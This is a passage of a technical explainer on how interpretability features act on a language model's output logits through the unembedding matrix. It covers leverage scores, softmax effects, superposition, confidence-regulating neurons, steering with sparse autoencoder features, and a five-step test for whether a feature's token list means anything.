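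In the toy model, A, B and C each have a score of 2/3 and D has a score of 0. The best direction for A is (2, −1), which changes the logits by (2, −1, −1, 0), so A receives 4/6 of the squared effect. Pointing f along A's own row gives A only half. D's score is 0 because its logit always equals the mean of the four logits, so no direction changes it relative to that mean.

*Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (2014) notes that a row has a score of 1 if part of it is perpendicular to all other rows. A row of the centred matrix can score at most 1 − 1/V, because subtracting the mean moves every other token slightly. In the alternative toy matrix, a direction isolates D, so D reaches that limit, which is 3/4.

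The scores of all V tokens add up to d, so the average score is d/V. This is 1.5% for GPT-2 small and 3.2% for Llama 3 8B, which has d = 4,096 and V = 128,256. Training can distribute the total unevenly, but it cannot raise the average unless d or V changes. At most 2d tokens can score 50% or more, which is 1,536 tokens in GPT-2 small and 8,192 in Llama 3 8B, so only a small part of the vocabulary can be even loosely isolated.

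### Why a feature can still look clean

A feature can still be useful when 97% of its squared effect falls on the wrong tokens. To see why, take d = 4,096 and V = 128,256 again, and suppose the rows of W are random vectors of length 1. Let f be 20 times the target's row, which raises the target's logit by 20.

The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√4,096, or 1/64. A typical other token's logit therefore moves by about 20/64, or 0.3, and is as likely to fall as to rise. The largest rise among the other tokens is about 1.4.

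The target token's squared effect is 400. Each other token's is only about 0.1, but the 128,255 of them add up to about 12,500. The target's share of the total is therefore 3.1%, close to the average leverage score.

Now suppose that all tokens start with equal probability. The push multiplies the target's exponential by e^20, about 485 million, and the others' by 1.05 on average. The target's new probability is

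485,000,000 / (485,000,000 + 128,255 × 1.05) ≈ 99.97%

The result would still round to 99.97% if the other logits hadn't moved. The squared effect is large only because it sums tiny changes over a huge vocabulary, while the softmax exponentiates each change separately. This calculation uses random rows, not measurements of a trained model, but it shows that a low leverage score doesn't prevent a feature from picking out one token.

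For other starting points, let a be the change in the target's logit and δ_i the change in another token's. The target's odds, its probability divided by that of everything else, become

new odds = old odds × e^a / (average of e^(δ_i))

where the average weights each other token by its probability before the change. A token with a probability of one in a million reaches about 99.8% after a rise of 20 if the leading tokens don't move. But with a rise of only 5, a token that starts from the uniform distribution reaches just 0.1%. From there, it needs a rise of about ln V, or 11.8, to get half the probability. So the same feature can look perfectly specific in its logit effect and make no visible difference to the output.

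The formula also shows which side effects matter. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, writes the two ways of measuring a change as sums over the same pairs of tokens:

squared logit effect = (1/V) · sum of (e_s − e_t)²

KL divergence ≈ (1/2) · sum of p_s p_t (e_s − e_t)²

The approximation holds for small changes. The first sum weights all pairs equally, and nearly all of them consist of improbable tokens. The second sum puts almost all its weight on pairs of plausible tokens.

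Xu gives the example of a sentence about pouring milk, which could continue with "cup" or "glass". If the two are equally likely, raising the logit of "cup" by 1 and lowering that of "glass" by 1 makes "cup" about 7.4 times as probable as "glass". Making the same change to two very unlikely words has the same squared logit effect but barely changes the next-token probabilities.

### Words with similar rows

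Treating the rows of W as random can understate side effects in a trained model. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that the average squared cosine between rows of W in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families was roughly 1/d, as it would be for random rows. But that average barely reflects the few rows that are very similar to a given row. With 128,256 tokens and d = 4,096, the squared cosines between one random row and all the others add up to about 31, and ten similar rows with a cosine of 0.6 would add only 3.6.

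Training creates such relatives by pulling together the rows of words that can follow the same text. Liu and colleagues give the example of "cats" and "dogs", which can both follow "I like". Spelling variants are another source. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) counts 22 distinct tokens in a set of variants that differ in capitalization, leading spaces and surrounding special characters.

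The next table extends the 20-logit example to a target with one relative. The first two result columns assume that f points along the target's row. The last column gives the length of the shortest f that raises the target's logit by 20 without changing the relative's, which is 20/√(1 − c²) when the cosine between their rows is c. All figures are calculated from the model with random rows.

| Cosine with the relative | Rise of the relative | Target's probability | Length of f that spares the relative |
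|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.97% | 20 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 99.94% | 25 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 88% | 46 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 55% | 142 |

When a feature points along the target token's row, a related token whose row has a cosine of 0.6 with the target's gets almost no probability, because the target's logit is still 8 higher. At a cosine of 0.9, the related token gets 12% of the probability, and with ten such tokens the target would get only about 42%.

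A different direction avoids most of this damage, but the vector has to be longer. At a cosine of 0.9 its length must be 46, while the final normalisation with gains of 1 gives the whole hidden state a length of 64. It also moves unrelated tokens more, by about 0.7 logits each, but the target still reaches a probability of 99.97%. At a cosine of 0.99, the vector would have to be longer than the hidden state can be, unless the gains or the rows are larger.

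If n tokens have the same unembedding row, every direction moves their logits equally, so none can have a leverage score above 1/n. This isn't necessarily a fault, because it may be appropriate for a feature that represents a word to raise several of its spellings together. A later part of the network can then make a smaller adjustment that selects the right one. In that case, it makes more sense to assess how cleanly the feature acts on the group than on one token.

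### Other tokens that lead along the way

A direction may raise its target's logit more than any other token's and still promote a wrong token at moderate strength. Suppose the current top token has a logit of 10, which the direction doesn't change. The target starts at −5 and rises by 1 per unit of strength, while a third token starts at 5 and rises by 0.6. The third token becomes the most likely at a strength of 8.3, and the target doesn't overtake it until 25. At a strength of 15, the third token has 96% of the three tokens' combined probability.

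Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, observed this kind of leak in Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. They used a linear probe, a direction that predicts from the hidden state whether a concept is present, for the switch from a verb's base form to its third-person form. After a text ending in "to build and", the model favoured "maintain" and "operate". Adding enough of the probe's direction produced "maintains" and "operates", but at intermediate strengths much of the probability went to unrelated tokens such as "to".

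Their remedy, dual steering, adds the probe's direction to the average row W^T p instead of to the hidden state. This average row is the quantity that the best fit has to match in the moment-matching condition. The method then solves for the hidden state whose distribution has the new average row. Park and colleagues prove that, among the distributions with a given probe value, this procedure finds the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution, if such a distribution exists. In the Gemma example, the probability moved directly from the base forms to the third-person forms.

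The path through the hidden states is generally curved, because the best direction depends on which tokens are plausible at each point. The proof that the method best preserves everything except the concept also assumes that the probe is right for every hidden state and that the model's distribution splits into a part for the concept and a part for the rest. The method is also limited by W, because an average of W's rows always lies inside their convex hull.

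### Several features at once

Side effects from different features add up. Suppose that k features are active, each pointing along the random row of a different token, and that all have the same strength. Their vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the total length grows as √k. If the normalisation fixes that length at 64 and nothing else contributes to the hidden state, each target's logit rises by about 64/√k. The calculated results for d = 4,096 and V = 128,256 are:

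| Active features | Rise of each target | Combined probability of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 20.2 | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 14.3 | 99.6% |
| 50 | 9.1 | 77% |
| 100 | 6.4 | 32% |

Each untargeted token's logit moves by about 1, whatever k is. With 100 features, most of the probability goes to the 128,156 untargeted tokens, because no target's logit rises far enough above theirs.

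The targets also interfere with one another. With ten or more features of equal strength, two targets typically differ by 1.3 to 1.4 logits, so one is roughly four times as probable as the other. The earlier layers could correct this by adjusting each feature's strength, but the right adjustment depends on which other features are active. The earlier estimate that about 167 random tokens can rank above all others at once assumes the hidden state already includes this correction.

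### Superposition

Features can be crowded in a space of d dimensions, just as the V token rows are. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses the term superposition for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions. At most d directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. For instance, among 128,256 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine between any two is about 0.1.

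Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, on perpendicular axes, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. When features overlap, an active one interferes with others by making them look slightly active. Rare features seldom interfere because they are seldom active together, and a ReLU can remove small amounts of interference.

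*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires, in addition to overlap, that a decoder can recover each feature with a stated accuracy. With two features in one dimension, a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a ReLU decoder can recover both almost perfectly if they are active rarely enough. One feature makes the stored number positive and the other makes it negative, so the sign identifies the active feature unless both are active.

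A single linear decoder that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly as the square of the number of features active at once. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation can work with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. A language model's output layer also begins with a linear step, but its task is easier than recovering exact feature values. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a small unwanted logit multiplies a token's relative probability by a factor close to 1, while a large intended logit multiplies it by millions.

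Superposition doesn't get around the rank limit. However many features a model has, at most d of their logit effects are linearly independent. If GPT-2 small, where d is 768, has 768 features with independent effects, some weighted sum of those effects exactly reproduces the effect of any other feature. Many different combinations of features could therefore produce the same change in the logits, so a researcher can't tell from the logits alone which features were active, although assuming that only a few are active at a time may narrow the choice.

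Thousands of logit effects can still be different enough to distinguish. Their similarity depends on W as well as on the feature directions, since the dot product of two logit effects is

(Af)·(Ag) = f^T A^T A g

In the toy model, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their logit effects, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 0), have a cosine of 1/2 because both lower C's logit. Perpendicular features can thus have overlapping effects on the vocabulary. It is also possible for two features that are not perpendicular to have logit effects that are.

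Even in a model with only d features, all perpendicular, a feature would slightly change the logits of many unrelated tokens, because the model has more tokens than dimensions. These side effects are therefore not evidence of superposition.

Liu and colleagues propose that overlap explains why wider models have lower loss. In their small networks with strong superposition, the loss fell in proportion to 1/d across a wide range of feature frequencies. When they fitted a power law to the losses of the four model families, the part that depends on d fell as d^(−0.91), which is close to their prediction.

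The argument that overlap between token rows substantially raises the loss is less convincing. In the 20-logit example, the side effects on other tokens add only about 0.00001 nats. Liu and colleagues recognise that longer rows could make this kind of loss arbitrarily small, but suggest that row length is limited because a context with several possible continuations needs several tokens with similar logits. Their theory also predicts that a narrower output layer should do much worse. If part of the loss were proportional to one over the rank of W, reducing the rank of Llama-7B's output layer from 4,096 to about 1,000 would have roughly quadrupled that part, but Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot found only a slight rise in perplexity. Wider models also have more capacity in every other layer, so we can't conclude from the exponent that the output layer is responsible.

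### Directions with weak effects

The null space of W is the set of vectors f for which Wf = 0. A feature in the null space has no direct effect on any logit. If W has full rank d, its null space contains only the zero vector. After centring, the null space may also include one direction that raises all the original logits equally. Every other direction changes the relative logits of at least some tokens.

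GPT-2 small's W can't produce most changes in its 50,257 logits, but this limit on outputs doesn't imply that some directions in the 768-dimensional hidden state have no effect on the logits.

Some directions have very weak effects. A step of length 1 along the i-th singular direction of the centred matrix W changes the logits by a vector of length σ_i, the corresponding singular value. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 small's singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of 768. They call the last few directions an effective null space.

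A feature can still use these directions to change the output through the final normalisation. Suppose it adds a vector in the effective null space that increases the squared length of x, the input to the normalisation layer, by 50%. The layer then divides by a larger root mean square, which scales everything else in x by 1/√1.5, about 0.82, relative to its value without the added vector. Without biases, all gaps between logits shrink by the same factor, so a lead of 10 logits becomes 8.2. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of the tokens barely changes. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work this way, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found features with a similar effect.

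Weak directions can also matter apart from this route. Xu studied the weakest 5% of singular directions in seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Their average squared singular value was 31 to 41% of the average over all directions, so they were far from null. Only the two Qwen3 models had any near-null directions, with two or three each.

Xu replaced the part of the hidden state along these directions with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with that of changes of the same length in random directions. The normalisation's scale was held fixed, which ruled out the indirect route. The logits moved less than under the random changes, but the next-token distribution changed several times more, measured by KL divergence. The most probable token changed in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for random directions.

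Xu's explanation is that the most plausible tokens differ unusually strongly along these directions, although the vocabulary as a whole varies little. In every model, the rows for the two most likely tokens differed more along these directions than the rows for two tokens drawn according to how often the model predicts each one. The effect also disappeared when Xu flattened the distribution with a high softmax temperature, which gives implausible tokens more weight. A researcher who ranks features by the size of their logit effects could therefore overlook one that decides between "cup" and "glass".

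However, the average effect came mostly from a minority of documents, and the median document's loss changed hardly more than it did under random directions. In nine of the ten models, removing the strongest 5% of directions did at least as much total damage. In eight of the ten, when the top token changed, the previous runner-up took its place less often than under random changes, so the weak directions don't act as a simple switch between the two leading tokens either.

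## Output features found in trained models, and how to test them

To see which tokens a feature affects, researchers usually multiply its vector by W and list the tokens with the largest results. This is a version of the logit lens, a technique that applies the output layer directly to a vector from inside the network. The method requires only one matrix multiplication and no input text, and the lists often contain clearly related words. They are a good source of hypotheses, but even a random direction can produce a list of related words because of the geometry of W.

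### Neurons that raise, lower or split the vocabulary

Each transformer layer contains thousands of neurons, each with a fixed output vector. A neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies its output vector by that number, and adds the result to the network's internal vector. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied these output vectors by W in five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights.

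They were looking for neurons that recur from copy to copy, so they measured how strongly activations correlate across copies on 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they randomly mixed the neurons within each layer and took the best correlations again. In one copy, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons beat the baseline by more than 0.5. Almost all of these recurring neurons in the later layers had one of three kinds of logit effect:

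- Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small set of related tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. One raises the integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
- Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

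A program can find these neurons from the distribution of each neuron's logit effects over the vocabulary. Prediction and suppression neurons have high kurtosis (a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3), which means that a few values lie very far from the mean. The skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons have high variance.

Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. All five copies followed this pattern. Five Pythia models did too, which makes it unlikely that GPT-2's tied weights are the cause.

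Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think that neurons that suppress years are active when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate. A researcher who saw only the negative logit effect might have guessed that such a neuron marks contexts where a year is out of place.

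High kurtosis shows that a neuron affects some tokens unusually strongly, but not that it affects only those tokens. If one token stands out and the values for the other 50,256 follow a normal distribution, the kurtosis reaches 10 when that token accounts for just 1.2% of the total squared deviation. Gurnee and colleagues use 10 as a cut-off in one of their plots. The other 98.8% can come from unrelated tokens. Even so, the token that stands out is about 24 standard deviations from the mean, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

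### Neurons that change the model's confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the smallest variance in its effect on the logits of any neuron in the model, but the 15th-largest weights. Training penalises large weights, so this neuron was probably useful. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalisation divided by a larger number. The output distribution became more spread out, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron one layer earlier, whose output vector points in almost the opposite direction (cosine −0.886), makes the distribution less spread out.

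Stolfo and colleagues, who described the nearly null directions of GPT-2 small's W, also studied neurons that regulate the model's confidence, which they call entropy neurons. They measured how much of these neurons' effect passes through the normalisation. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in loss, once with the normalisation free to adjust, which gives the total effect, and once with its scale frozen, which gives the direct effect. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

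Entropy neurons seem to matter when a model might become too confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave the GPT-2 Small model sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact repetition, which the model can predict easily. During the repetition, they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average over the first 100 tokens. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

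Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency in the training text. Such a neuron affects the whole vocabulary, so the tokens at the top of its list are little help in working out its function. One example, in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies because, according to Stolfo and colleagues, the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequencies warrant.

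### Descriptions based on what a feature does

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned list. Each vector on the list is a feature, and its coefficient in the sum is the feature's activation.

The standard way to label such a feature is to collect texts where its activation is high and ask a language model what they have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two methods based on the output. VocabProj multiplies the feature by W and passes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to the language model. TokenChange raises the feature's activation on 32 random passages and collects the tokens whose logits change most.

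For one feature, the activating texts were about business and competition, while the output tokens were about war, which suggests that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 features, the descriptions from activating texts and from VocabProj were similar for 41. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, VocabProj gave a more general version of the same concept. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation. The sample contained only features whose descriptions had passed both of the study's tests, so agreement is probably lower among features in general.

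One of these tests measures how well a description matches the feature's effect. The model writes text with the feature amplified, and again with each of two random features amplified. A second language model then picks the set of texts that fits the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing. The researchers chose the strengths so that all three features changed the next-token distribution by the same KL divergence, because otherwise the second model might have picked the most distorted text.

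Descriptions based on the output usually did better on this test, while those based on activating texts were better at predicting what activates the feature. Combining the methods worked best, but the judge was still right only about 66% of the time for features of the vector that passes between layers, and 45 to 50% for features of the neurons' combined output. *The Residual Stream*, on the website Neuronpedia, likewise describes a labelling method that uses the top logits and is better at recognising features for a particular next token.

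Token lists can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, for which no activating text was known, and built prompts from their output descriptions and token lists. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the vector between layers and 9% of those from the neurons' output. In 73% of the successful cases, a prompt with only a start-of-text marker and one token from the lists was enough. A fair control would use the same number of prompts with random tokens, since unusual two-token prompts may activate many features whatever the token is.

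### Features that can steer the output

Steering means changing a model's internal vector to make it write about a chosen concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that it often fails because researchers choose features by what activates them. They define two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record the best-ranked token from the list. With rank r and probability p, they compute

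(1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the value without amplification.

In two Gemma-2 models, most features in the first half of the network had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and few features scored high on both. Amplifying these few often failed to produce the top word on their lists. One has "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it made the model write "lenses" over and over, as if the previous word had been "contact".

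When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a short generated text rose from 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random feature sets of the same size brought no improvement. Some of this gain follows from the definitions, because the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. The results on AxBench are more independent. In this steering benchmark, a language model rates how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions.

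| Method on Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All features, original AxBench results | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered features with the original results. The filtered scores are 1.9 and 1.2 times those from their own unfiltered run. Filtering also drops the concepts that belong to the rejected features, so the average covers easier concepts than the averages for other methods. The output score seems to help, but less than reported.

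*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by how well they correlate with a behaviour is also suboptimal. Features whose vectors were similar to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, including some that selection by correlation had missed. This makes sense for output features, since similar vectors have similar effects on the logits.

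### Direct and indirect effects on a word

A feature can raise a word's logit indirectly, by activating other features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They replaced its neurons with features that each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. Some late features, which they labelled "say DAG", directly raise the logit of the "DAG" token. Features for the word "Analytics" contribute mostly by activating "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and beyond.

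To check this, the researchers reversed the sign of a group's activations and observed how the later groups and the output changed. Reversing the "Digital" or "Analytics" features weakened the "say DA_" group, as they had predicted from their diagram. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so the experiment doesn't capture any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

Ameisen and colleagues also multiplied a "say a game name" feature by the input vectors of other features. Many of its strongest connections were to features unrelated to games. Two features can have a large dot product simply because millions of them share the same space, and the connection has no effect if they are never active together. Weighting the connections by how often both features were active ranked more sensible ones highest.

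Products with W have the same problem, since a feature may strongly raise the logit of a token that is never plausible in the contexts where the feature is active. Weighting each token's logit effect by the probability the model gives it in those contexts would rank such tokens lower.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) extends the logit lens to effects on later words. Write x_ℓ(t) for the internal vector at layer ℓ and position t. The method computes

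J_ℓ = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂x_ℓ(t)

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. This d × d matrix describes how a small change at layer ℓ typically affects the final vectors. The Jacobian lens multiplies an internal vector by J_ℓ, normalises the result and applies W. Each row of W J_ℓ is then a direction for one token. The ordinary logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged. The two agree closely in the last layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable results in earlier layers, though not in roughly the first third.

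In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the five most probable answers in 88% of trials. The researchers also derived a vector for each concept from the model's response to "Tell me about" the concept, and split it into a combination of 16 token directions and a remainder. At equal magnitude, swapping the combination worked in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%. When they held the relevant token coordinates at their original values, the success rate for the remainder fell from 5% to zero, so even this small effect passed through the token directions.

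The combination contained only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's squared length. That share alone means little, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has about 6% of its squared length in the best combination of 16 out of 128,256 random directions. (Claude Sonnet 4.5's dimensions are not public, so this comparison is rough.) The swaps are much better evidence. But to give the two parts equal magnitude, the researchers had to enlarge the combination nearly four times as much as the remainder, so the result shows each part's effect per unit of length, not its contribution in normal use.

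Checking only the next token can be misleading. In another experiment, researchers added the direction for "lightning" while the model processed a user's message. The model didn't write "lightning" at the start of its reply, but wrote it later, when it reported which thought it had detected.

### Why a sensible list proves little

Suppose W has a row for each of GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens, and the rows all have the same length and are mostly unrelated. If we multiply W by a random direction, the logit changes are spread like draws from a normal distribution. The largest is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the tenth-largest about 3.5. Even a random direction therefore has a top ten that looks well separated from the rest of the vocabulary.

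The list will often look meaningful too, because related tokens have similar rows. If two rows have a cosine of c, random directions change their logits with a correlation of c. When the top token's logit changes by 4.2 standard deviations, a token whose row has a cosine of 0.9 with the top token's row has an expected change of 0.9 × 4.2, or about 3.8 standard deviations, which is enough for the top ten. Because the actual change varies around this value, the token makes the list about three quarters of the time. A token with a cosine of 0.6 makes it about 11% of the time, compared with 0.02% for an unrelated token.

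If the top token has four spelling variants whose rows have a cosine of 0.9 with its own, about three of them will usually appear with it in the list of top tokens. A researcher would see the same word in four spellings and conclude that the direction is a feature for that word, and a language model used to write labels would probably produce the same label. The rows of a real W also differ in length, and tokens with long rows appear at the top of many lists.

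Searching many features also makes chance findings more likely. Among 16,000 random directions, the most extreme single change would be about 6 standard deviations above the mean, so anyone who searches a large sparse autoencoder for striking examples should expect a few at that level by chance.

### A test in five steps

1. **Centre the logit effect.** For a vector v that a layer adds just before the final normalisation, multiply each coordinate by its gain, divide by the rms of the whole internal vector, multiply by W and subtract the mean over the vocabulary. With layer normalisation, first subtract the mean of v's coordinates, and leave out the offset β. Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Arad and colleagues instead normalise the feature's vector as if it were the whole internal vector. This discards its size, and in GPT-2 it also adds the same bias, Wβ, to every feature's list.

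2. **Compare it with random directions.** These should have the same length as the feature and the same spectrum, meaning that they use the strong and weak singular directions of W to the same extent. A simple way is to write the feature as a weighted sum of the singular directions of the centred W and flip the sign of each weight at random. This preserves both the length and the total squared logit effect. If the feature lies almost entirely along one singular direction, flipping signs hardly changes it, so it is better to rotate it among directions with similar singular values. Whoever rates the token lists for coherence shouldn't know which ones come from random directions.

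3. **Compare its concentration with the leverage score.** Divide the target token's share of the squared effect by its leverage score, the largest share any direction could give it. A ratio of 1 means that no direction isolates the token better. In the toy model, f = (1, 0) gives A half the squared effect, and A's leverage score is 2/3, so the ratio is 3/4.

4. **Intervene and measure probabilities.** Add the feature at several strengths, including those that occur in ordinary text, and record the probabilities of the target and of other tokens. Then remove the feature where it is naturally active and see whether the target becomes less probable. Strong amplification alone is not enough, because a strong push along a random direction also makes its top token dominant.

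5. **Separate the direct path from effects through later layers.** Repeat the intervention with the outputs of all later layers frozen at their original values, and once more with the scale of the final normalisation frozen as well. The last version measures the direct effect through W. The difference between the two frozen versions is due to the normalisation, and the rest of the total effect comes from later layers.

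Some features act on a group of tokens, such as the spellings of a word. The third step then needs the largest share of the squared effect that any direction can give to the whole group. This share equals the largest eigenvalue of the sum of q_t q_t^T over the group, where q_t is token t's row in the coordinates used to define leverage scores. Tokens can receive a high share even when they move in opposite directions. In the toy model, f = (1, −1) gives A and B the entire squared effect, but it raises A and lowers B. If both have to rise equally, they can receive at most a third of the squared effect.

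The fourth step is necessary because a token near the top of the feature's list doesn't always become more probable. If the target's logit rises by 3 and those of the leading candidates rise by 4, the target becomes less probable.

The studies ran different parts of this test:

| Study | Compared with | Intervention | Separation of paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Randomly mixed neurons for activations; 20 random neurons for confidence | Fixed the activation | Recorded the normalisation's scale |
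| Stolfo and colleagues | 100 random neurons | Replaced the activation with its average | Froze the normalisation's scale |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Two random features | Amplified the feature | Measured the total effect |
| Arad and colleagues | Random sets of features | Amplified the feature | Measured the total effect |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Predictions from a diagram of the circuit | Reversed the activation | Traced direct and indirect paths with attention fixed |
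| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | The rest of the concept vector | Swapped and added directions | Held token coordinates fixed |

Most of the comparisons are with other neurons or features, so they can show that a feature is unusual among features, but not that its token list is more coherent than a random direction's. To measure concentration, Gurnee and colleagues use kurtosis and Stolfo and colleagues use variance. Neither measure accounts for how well W allows any direction to isolate the token.

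### Two features from Gemma-2

Arad and colleagues publish enough figures to work through much of the test for two features. The top five tokens for the first, from layer 8, are all spellings of "primary", and the top five for the second, from layer 22, are forms of "hair".

Centring doesn't change the order of the tokens, so both lists stay the same. They are equally coherent, and we would expect either one from a random direction that happens to favour one spelling of a common word. The second and third steps require the sizes of the logit effects as well as their ranking. We would also have to treat the spellings as a group, because five tokens with nearly identical rows can't have individual leverage scores much above 1/5.

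The intervention clearly separates the two features, with an output score of 0.808 for "hair" and 0.000005 for "primary". Because the factor 1 − r/V is at most 1, a "hair" token must have reached a probability of at least 0.808. If it started at one in a million, its odds rose by a factor of about 4 million, which is a rise of about 15 logits relative to the other tokens.

That figure comes from a very high steering strength, ten times the largest activation on the prompt. Testing other strengths shows whether the feature is useful for steering. At a low strength the feature had no visible effect, at a well-chosen strength the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength the model just repeated "hair".

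When the researchers amplified the "primary" feature strongly, the model mostly repeated "school". The direct path through W favours "primary", so the later layers must have changed the result. Apparently, the feature affected those layers as if the current word were "primary", so the model predicted what usually comes next. The feature's input score of 0.822 supports this, because it means the feature is mostly active on the tokens that the logit lens lists. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0, so it isn't simply a detector for the word "hair".

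The "hair" feature's output score of 0.808 combines the feature's direct effect with any effect added by the layers after the 22nd. Freezing those layers and repeating the intervention would show how much of the score comes from W alone.
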